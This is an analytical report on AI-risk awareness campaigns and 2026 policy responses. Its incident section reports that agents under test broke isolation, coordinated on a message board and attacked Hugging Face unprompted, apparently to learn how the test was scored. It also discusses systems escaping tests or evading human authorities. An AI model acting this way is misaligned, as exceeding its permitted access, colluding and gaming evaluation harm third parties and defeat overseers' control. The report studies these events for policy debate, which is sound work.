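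No published experiment seems to have given people an accurate summary of AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk and then measured the effects, including any change in support for a binding limit. Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of significance, a simple two-group experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. That is about 70 people per group for a d of 0.47, but about 6,300 for the effect on worry in the 27-country study and about 39,000 for the effect on support. Asking the same people before and after would reduce these numbers, but studies with 89 or 500 participants could easily miss effects as small as those in the 27-country study.

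Lasting effects on AI opinions are also largely untested. Neither Georgiadis nor Soares and Kestin followed up with their participants. In Poland, people who saw the consensus message still gave higher estimates of scientific agreement a week later, but that doesn't show that the message would change how they vote.

Changing how people vote may be the hardest effect to produce, because the last step in the gateway model is support for action, not giving the issue priority over others. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. But only about 2% of all voters thought this and also named AI as one of their two top issues, while 25% thought it and didn't. Persuading millions more people of the danger could therefore still change very few votes.

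Officials may react differently from the public, and no controlled experiment seems to have tested them either. About half of the previously uncommitted UK parliamentarians who met ControlAI later signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed without a meeting. ControlAI could find out fairly cheaply by choosing at random which of the willing offices to brief first, then comparing what briefed and unbriefed members said and did a few weeks later. This method would not work well for ministers, because there are too few of them and they seldom decide alone.

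## What have awareness campaigns changed in politics?

Most campaigns on AI risk have never had a controlled test, so the evidence about them comes from what politicians said and did afterwards. A campaign can have four kinds of result: attention, such as news coverage or a debate in parliament; public commitments from politicians, such as signed statements; a law or treaty; and a lower risk of catastrophe, which is the purpose of the other three.

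Nobody can directly measure whether awareness campaigns have reduced the risk, and attention might even increase it. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, had done more than anyone to speed up its development. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Warnings that a technology could become extremely powerful may also attract people who want that power.

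By the other three measures, the main campaigns did as follows.

| Campaign | Attention | Public commitments | Law or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | worldwide news | twelve members of the European Parliament asked for a summit | none |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | leaders quoted it in speeches | possibly some of the Bletchley Declaration | none |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | bestseller | hard to trace | none |
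| Call for red lines, September 2025 | launch at the United Nations | former presidents and prime ministers signed | none, with a deadline of December 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | worldwide news | former officials from both American parties signed | none, though later bills had a similar aim |
| Street protests, from 2023 | modest coverage | 60 UK parliamentarians criticised Google | none |
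| ControlAI in Britain, from late 2024 | two debates in the House of Lords | 125 signatures | an amendment and a bill, neither of them law |

### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk started a new one that year. A week after the letter, the British government published a plan to regulate AI lightly through existing regulators.

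On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded to the letter, writing that they shared some of its concerns. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on very powerful AI. This is good evidence that the letter helped put a summit on some politicians' agenda, although Britain held the summit rather than Biden and von der Leyen.

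The link between the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit is less direct than it appears from the dates. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out on 30 May, which is very little time to plan and agree an international meeting. Sunak had met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, and the official account of that meeting lists "existential threats" among the subjects. In April his government had announced the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute.

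The statement probably had more effect on how leaders justified the summit. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit opened. Von der Leyen had quoted it to the European Parliament in September, and in June UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told reporters that the world must take the experts' warnings seriously. Quoting hundreds of scientists lets a prime minister bring up human extinction with less risk of sounding eccentric.

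In the same speech, Sunak said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He accepted the campaigners' description of the danger but not that it called for a law. The attention also faded quickly, as the Paris summit's change of title suggests.

### Red lines, a ban and a bestseller

Several campaigns in the autumn of 2025 made more specific demands. On 22 September Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never use it for, and how to enforce these limits. The organisers gave examples, such as putting AI in control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to negotiate the actual limits.

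Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines. The September 2026 appeal by Finland, Norway and others came closest, because it mentioned capability thresholds, but it didn't define any. The organisers deserve some credit for setting a deadline, since it lets anyone check whether they succeeded.

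In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, which said the risk should be a priority, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

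*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. It calls for a worldwide treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The book won attention, but no government has proposed anything close to that limit.

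Street protests have been small, usually drawing a few dozen or a few hundred people. The largest network, PauseAI, began in the Netherlands in 2023. In June 2025 its members protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model weeks before publishing a safety report. Two months later 60 UK parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same accusation, although Google said it had kept its promises. In September hunger strikers outside the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic demanded an end to the AI race, and neither company agreed. Politicians could support the Seoul accusation more easily than that demand, because it only required them to ask a company to keep its commitments.

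### How ControlAI recruited parliamentarians

ControlAI's British campaign is the most thoroughly documented. Its staff write to parliamentarians they don't know, brief those who reply, and ask each of them to publicly sign a short statement. In it, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. They also ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

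The public signature matters because ControlAI is trying to create common knowledge. In a private briefing, one politician learns about the risk. With a published list, politicians can also see which colleagues are concerned, and those colleagues know that others can see it. García Martínez and her colleagues tested the statement on staffers and MPs, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred people later signed it. The staffers and MPs had misjudged what their colleagues would say in public, and a published list can correct that kind of mistake.

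In a 1978 article on thresholds, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how action can spread or stall when people wait for enough others to act first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 politicians are privately worried about AI. Five will sign a statement whatever others do, 20 will sign once 5 have, 40 once 25 have, and the last 35 only once 70 have. The first five bring in the 20, and those 25 bring in the 40. The list then stops at 65, even though all 100 are worried. If campaigners persuade five of the last 35 in person, the total reaches 70 and the other 30 sign too.

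García Martínez similarly reports that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. By February 2026, she wrote, the message was spreading "faster and faster".

The number of signatures does not show this. According to Andrea (2026), the head of ControlAI, more than 110 UK lawmakers had signed by the end of January, about fourteen months into the campaign, or about eight a month. The total was 125 on 5 May, according to lgonza, so at most 15 more signed in the following three months, or about five a month, perhaps because the most sympathetic politicians had already signed. García Martínez's other evidence, such as speeches and questions to ministers, could still have been growing.

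ControlAI also persuaded a larger share of the politicians it met. In the spring of 2025, about one in three went on to sign. A year later, about 48.5% did, counting only politicians who had not supported the campaign before the meeting. The increase may be due to practice or to introductions, because a politician who comes on a friend's recommendation is probably easier to convince.

Mass emails were much less effective than meetings. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, though some emails may have made MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

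### What happened to the amendment

In January 2026 the House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates, one on an international moratorium. Such debates oblige a minister to state the government's position, though they don't change the law. Two months later the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

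Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on 16 June, contains the text of new clause 12, which would have allowed ministers to create a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a "catastrophic risk", defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could have challenged it in the High Court.

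The press called this a "kill switch". It would not have limited what companies could develop. It also appears to have covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. It might therefore not have covered a model that escaped during a company's own tests, and it would not have covered any model running in an American data centre. Its most unusual part would have required ministers to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have introduced the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

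MPs debated new clause 12 along with many others, but apparently never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, and the clause is not among them. The government won all three votes easily, so the clause would probably have lost too. The bill then went to the Lords without it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it. Ministers argued that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*). This is a fair objection to relying on a national switch but a weaker one to having it, since a British hospital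 network might still be safer if a minister could disconnect a British data centre that was attacking it.

In October the government wrote its own clause. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), it would give ministers wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause and that such rules may delay British access to new models. The clause goes further than Sobel's in letting inspectors act before an emergency. But Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding and preventing AI cyber incidents, not stopping superintelligence.

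Sobel had meanwhile introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the human authorities responsible. Nobody could be sure a system met this definition until someone had built it, so the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources and technologies that could contribute to superintelligence.

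More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The government refused to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Still, asking for a ban was a stronger commitment than signing the original statement, which only asked the government to do what Labour had promised. Any Labour MP could sign that statement without opposing party policy.

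### Was the campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was at or near the top. They belong to a group with close ties to ControlAI, as they acknowledge. They count 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year.

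Thirty-two of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's are at Westminster. At Westminster alone, ControlAI's rate falls to 70 signatories a year, about half of them peers. The rates for MPs alone, calculated from lgonza's figures, look very different.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs a year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
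| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | a referendum on leaving the EU |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | a motion for a climate law |

On this count ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. Peers matter too, since they can amend bills, but they risk less by signing because they don't face voters.

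The choice of dates also affects the result. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says that ControlAI began asking for signatures that September. Counting from September, a period of 20 months, the Westminster rate would be 56 a year instead of 70. Zero Hour's figure is an average that includes any slow years, whereas ControlAI's covers only its early, energetic phase in Parliament. On the other hand, Zero Hour could recruit from two sets of MPs, because about half of the Commons changed at the 2024 election.

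lgonza's best reply is that the other campaigns had a head start. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge started. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, about three staff working on it, and a subject that many politicians had never heard of. That does make 125 signatures impressive. Nobody knows how to convert a head start into a number of signatures, though, so the comparison can't show whether ControlAI's method is better than anyone else's.

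Signatures are also a poor guide to results. Friends of the Earth's campaign, The Big Ask, got its climate law in 2008, three and a half years after it started, with a much larger staff, more than a hundred allied organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. Support can also easily disappear. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

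### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has tried its method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. Andrea says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The witnesses included Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Soares, and two people from ControlAI. Canadian lawmakers therefore heard a detailed case for limits on AI, largely from people who campaign for such limits.

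In Germany there is also one employee, and Andrea reports many meetings but no hearings or bills. In the United States, ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages asking lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence. If British experience is a guide, most of those messages changed little.

In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced Senate and House versions of a bill to ban superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version would also pause all AI training above 10^25 operations until a new department had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has stayed in committee.

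Milder bills have better prospects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate but would struggle to get the 67 needed to override a Trump veto.

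### Do campaigns do harm?

Critics have accused campaigners of exaggerating ever since the pause letter. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others, who replied that the letter was spreading hype about imaginary future minds. ControlAI's claims about experts are accurate, but it is less careful about the danger itself. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as if this were settled, while many researchers would say only that nobody yet knows how to develop it safely. Campaigners can answer that a substantial chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban, but in that case they don't need the stronger claim.

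Another complaint is that fear of AI helps the companies that already lead the industry. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain laboratory, argued in 2023 that some large companies were encouraging talk of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. Whether regulation favours large companies depends on the rule. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, since they are the closest to building it and small companies can't afford to train models using more than 10^25 operations. A licence for every advanced model, which one of the three milder bills would require, is easier for a rich company to obtain. A campaign that asks only for "binding regulation" could lead to either kind of rule.

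Campaigns might also turn AI into a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. The evidence so far is mixed. García Martínez found that a British politician's party made little difference in meetings. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and several Republican senators have called for action. But Sanders and Casar are both on the American left, and a ban that Republicans associate with them may be harder to pass. Consensus can also break down, as it did in Britain, where the climate law passed almost unanimously but a group of Conservative MPs was campaigning against net zero policies thirteen years later.

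The most common criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among the public. In Parliament, concern about present harms may even have helped ControlAI. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some members to ask whether existing law was adequate and to learn more about AI. Parliamentary time is limited, however, and ControlAI deliberately doesn't work on other problems, such as harm to workers or children from AI. It doesn't support a moratorium on data centres because that would not address the risk of extinction.

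### Would it have happened anyway?

Supporters and critics of the campaigns both assume that they made a difference. That is hard to establish because, between 2023 and 2026, AI also became much more capable, its harms became more visible, and campaigners became more numerous. A politician who signed a statement in 2026 may have been reacting to a briefing, a news story, a chatbot or a worried constituent. García Martínez herself lists faster AI progress and visible harms among the reasons for ControlAI's success. Other groups were also active, and some of the same parliamentarians may have heard from PauseAI first.

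Comparing countries could help separate a campaign's effect from other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members of the British parliament mentioned superintelligence 10 times in 2024 and 110 times in 2026, while in a similar country without a campaign the number rose from 10 to 70. The AI models and world news common to both countries would account for an increase of about 60, and the campaign could account for the other 40. This works only if mentions would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the campaign. They might not have, because Britain is unusual in having hosted the first AI summit and being home to DeepMind's headquarters.

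ControlAI plans to start work in the three remaining G7 countries. To test whether its campaigns have an effect, it could choose the order at random and count mentions of AI safety in each parliament before and after it arrives, though three countries are too few for a firm conclusion. Briefing politicians in random order would give a clearer answer, but supporters who talk to colleagues not yet briefed would reduce the difference between the two groups.

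Documents can sometimes settle whether a campaign shaped a particular text. ControlAI helped to write new clause 12 and drafted Sobel's bill, so neither would exist in its present form without the group. No similar evidence connects ControlAI to the government's October clause. Internal papers showing when officials first considered inspection powers, and which events or people they mentioned, would be much better evidence than the order in which things happened.

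ControlAI had its 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, so the July break-in at Hugging Face cannot be why politicians signed. The government changed its approach after the break-in. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reported in early September that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that on 12 October the government announced it would look at strengthening the cyber bill and at how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The summer's incidents explain that timing better than the campaign does. But Sobel had proposed his amendment four months before the break-in, so MPs who wanted to respond to the break-in already had a text to work from.

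## Did the incidents and insider warnings of 2026 move governments?

When British MPs wanted to respond to the break-in at Hugging Face, one of them had already drafted a suitable clause. This fits a model that the political scientist John Kingdon described in the 1980s, in which policy changes when leaders recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and political conditions are favourable, for example because the public mood has shifted. The Option Space, a blog on AI governance, explains that this coincidence opens a "policy window", which soon closes unless someone is ready to push a proposal through it.

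A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and can open the way to new policy. It can make leaders recognise the problem overnight, but it doesn't give them a policy to adopt, and it may not change what they want. A focusing event doesn't have to hurt anyone. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and campaigners and officials used the attention to amend the EU's AI Act and set up safety institutes, though internationally they got only declarations.

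Several events in 2026 could have opened another window.

| Date | Event | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | In June the US government seeks early access to top models and makes Anthropic withdraw two |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A senator questions OpenAI; Britain considers new powers |
| 28 July | Over 1,100 AI company employees ask for help to pace development | No government adopts the idea |
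| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Senate leaders negotiate a safety bill |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | The US and Chinese governments reject it; six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes legislation | Britain calls, on the same day, for humans to keep control of AI |

The order of events doesn't show that one caused another. Stronger evidence would be a document that names the event, or a policy change that only the event explains.

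### A model that was too good at hacking

In April Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that it would let only selected organisations use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but could not tell how much the model helped in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards.

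That month, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

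These were probably the federal government's most forceful steps against AI developers all year, and they came before the July break-in. For 19 days the department enforced something close to a binding limit, though it covered the release of two models, not the development of new ones. Mythos is a likely cause, because officials had just seen from it what such models could do. But governments also use export controls to keep technology from rivals, so the episode doesn't show that officials feared losing control of AI.

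Secrecy makes the government's reasons hard to check. LaCasse reports that the White House shared the outline of its framework with a few companies in August, that more than two dozen advocates asked it to publish the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. The Information reports that the administration was still refusing to release them in early November.

### The break-in and the employees' letter

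In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the attack lasted for days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage.

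Lawmakers and researchers called for stricter oversight of autonomous AI, but in August most people in the Engagious dial tests had not heard of the incident. Those who had could still disagree about what it meant. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that the year's hacks might reflect an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence across the industry. He considers the difference irrelevant to his argument, but it matters for policy because negligence calls for better security and perhaps fines, whereas an uncontrollable technology is a reason to limit what companies build.

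On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Frontier Act. It would require the largest developers to be open about their models, accept independent evaluation and report serious incidents promptly. Politicians from opposing parties rarely agree on a detailed bill within three weeks, so they had probably started work on it before the break-in. The break-in may still have helped by making the proposal look timely.

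Other responses refer directly to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit would not exist without the break-in, but it seeks to hold one company responsible for past conduct and sets no limit for the industry.

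On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. No government took up the proposal. Amodei linked to the letter six weeks later in an essay with nearly the same title, so it may have influenced the companies more than the government.

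### A resignation reaches the Senate

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports his warning that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by 2030. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction but that the danger would come from systems that improved themselves faster than people could supervise them.

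Evan Hubinger replied within hours that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, and that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similar. He added that senior employees were generally the most concerned. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows that he was writing in a personal capacity. These three chose to speak, so their views may not be typical even of Anthropic's staff.

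Two days after Coxon resigned, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that three senators were working on a safety bill "motivated largely by" his resignation, according to LaCasse. The senators were Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning moved politicians, though the sources were anonymous and may have wanted the bill to sound urgent.

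According to Common Dreams, the bill would legally require developers of the most powerful models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe releases. But Speaker Mike Johnson sent House members home to campaign for the midterms, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess, and this made a law before January 2027 unlikely. At about the same time, California's governor signed two AI safety laws, which will create a system for approving outside assessors by 2028 and a register of AI auditors by 2029. Coxon probably had little influence on those laws, because legislatures usually take months to pass a bill.

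The resignation may have moved senators more than the break-in did because far more people heard about it. Common Dreams reported that the announcement got 153 million views in 36 hours, though this counts how often the post appeared on a screen, not how many people read it. The break-in also made Coxon's warning more believable, and he called such attacks "warning shots". Without the break-in, the same resignation might have attracted much less notice.

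Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column, suggests that the campaign around Coxon was organised. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted, and the column says that the first three accounts to promote him belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund linked to an Anthropic investor. Whistleblowers often arrange publicity in advance, and this doesn't affect whether the warning is true. Coxon also had little to gain financially from promoting Anthropic, because he left after four months, before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Mint also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so his complaint was more about where the race was leading than about anything the company had already done.

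### What the company heads agreed to

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress could become too fast for people to understand and control it. The second was the break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

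He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to AI companies that employees have, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei names the Hugging Face incident in the essay, so it clearly influenced him. Coxon's influence is less clear. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks how to pace development, which suggests that company leaders were considering it before the resignation.

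Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei, but they did not necessarily want the same slowdown. Altman promised to let evaluators in. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would reduce misuse, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one, which was Amodei's first concern.

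### The charge of "regulatory capture"

On 13 September David Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it should control. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for regulatory capture, or "an election-season psyop". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length and gives an example of capture, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline.

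Sacks told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence and mocked the idea that they needed relief from antitrust law. A company can slow down alone, as he says, but competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may well break that law. The *Against AI Regulatory Capture* column, which takes his side, acknowledges that such talks would be legally risky unless the government took part.

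He preferred to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. Townhall argues that this is fairer to start-ups, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, while liability depends on what the product does. The European Union will try a version of this approach when its strict rules on product liability start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

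Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for a disaster that kills a billion people than for one that merely bankrupts the company, and after an extinction there would be no court to hear the case. Sacks's approach could therefore deter many cyberattacks and still leave companies with too little reason to avoid a catastrophe.

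Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but thought this was a reason not to let the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks and Karpf both distrusted the companies' motives but favored nearly opposite remedies. This is one reason why suspicion of the companies didn't lead to support for any particular law.

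In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposed a pause but outlined legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This partly answered Sacks's challenge, but AI Futures Project forecasters estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that this delay by a single company would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sacks called the new plan regulatory capture too.

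### How governments responded in the autumn

On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures. Each company promised to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

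The accord's text appears to reflect the summer's events. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the controls should ensure that models do not hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways. The outside auditor also resembles Amodei's evaluators, but is not promised the access that employees have. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law.

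The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An accord that relies on internal teams works only if managers listen to them. Outside auditors could help, but they too would report to the company's board.

The US and Chinese governments had agreed in May to talk about AI, so the summer's incidents did not prompt the talks between Trump and Xi, but they probably changed the agenda. In May the reported worries were terrorists and criminal gangs, while in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also suggested uncontrollable agents as a concern. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard cited Coxon's warning when it urged the two presidents to make a binding accord, but they agreed only to a dialogue and an incident channel. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel'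 for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the meeting Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too.

World leaders gather at the United Nations every September with or without an incident, but France, which was presiding over the Security Council, arranged an emergency session on AI, and the Nordic appeal asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who organises diplomatic meetings on AI safety, expected no binding agreement from the General Assembly's September meeting. He hoped governments would first agree on definitions and voluntary steps, then add binding rules once the evidence was undeniable.

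Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for human control on 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. The announcements were too close together for either to have caused the other. Burnham shared Amodei's concern that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so he was not only reacting to hackers. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. But he also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September, and the bill may now have to wait for countries that see less urgency.

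### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. They expect a crisis to weaken opponents of action and shorten the time for decisions. They discuss Chernobyl briefly and three other crises at length.

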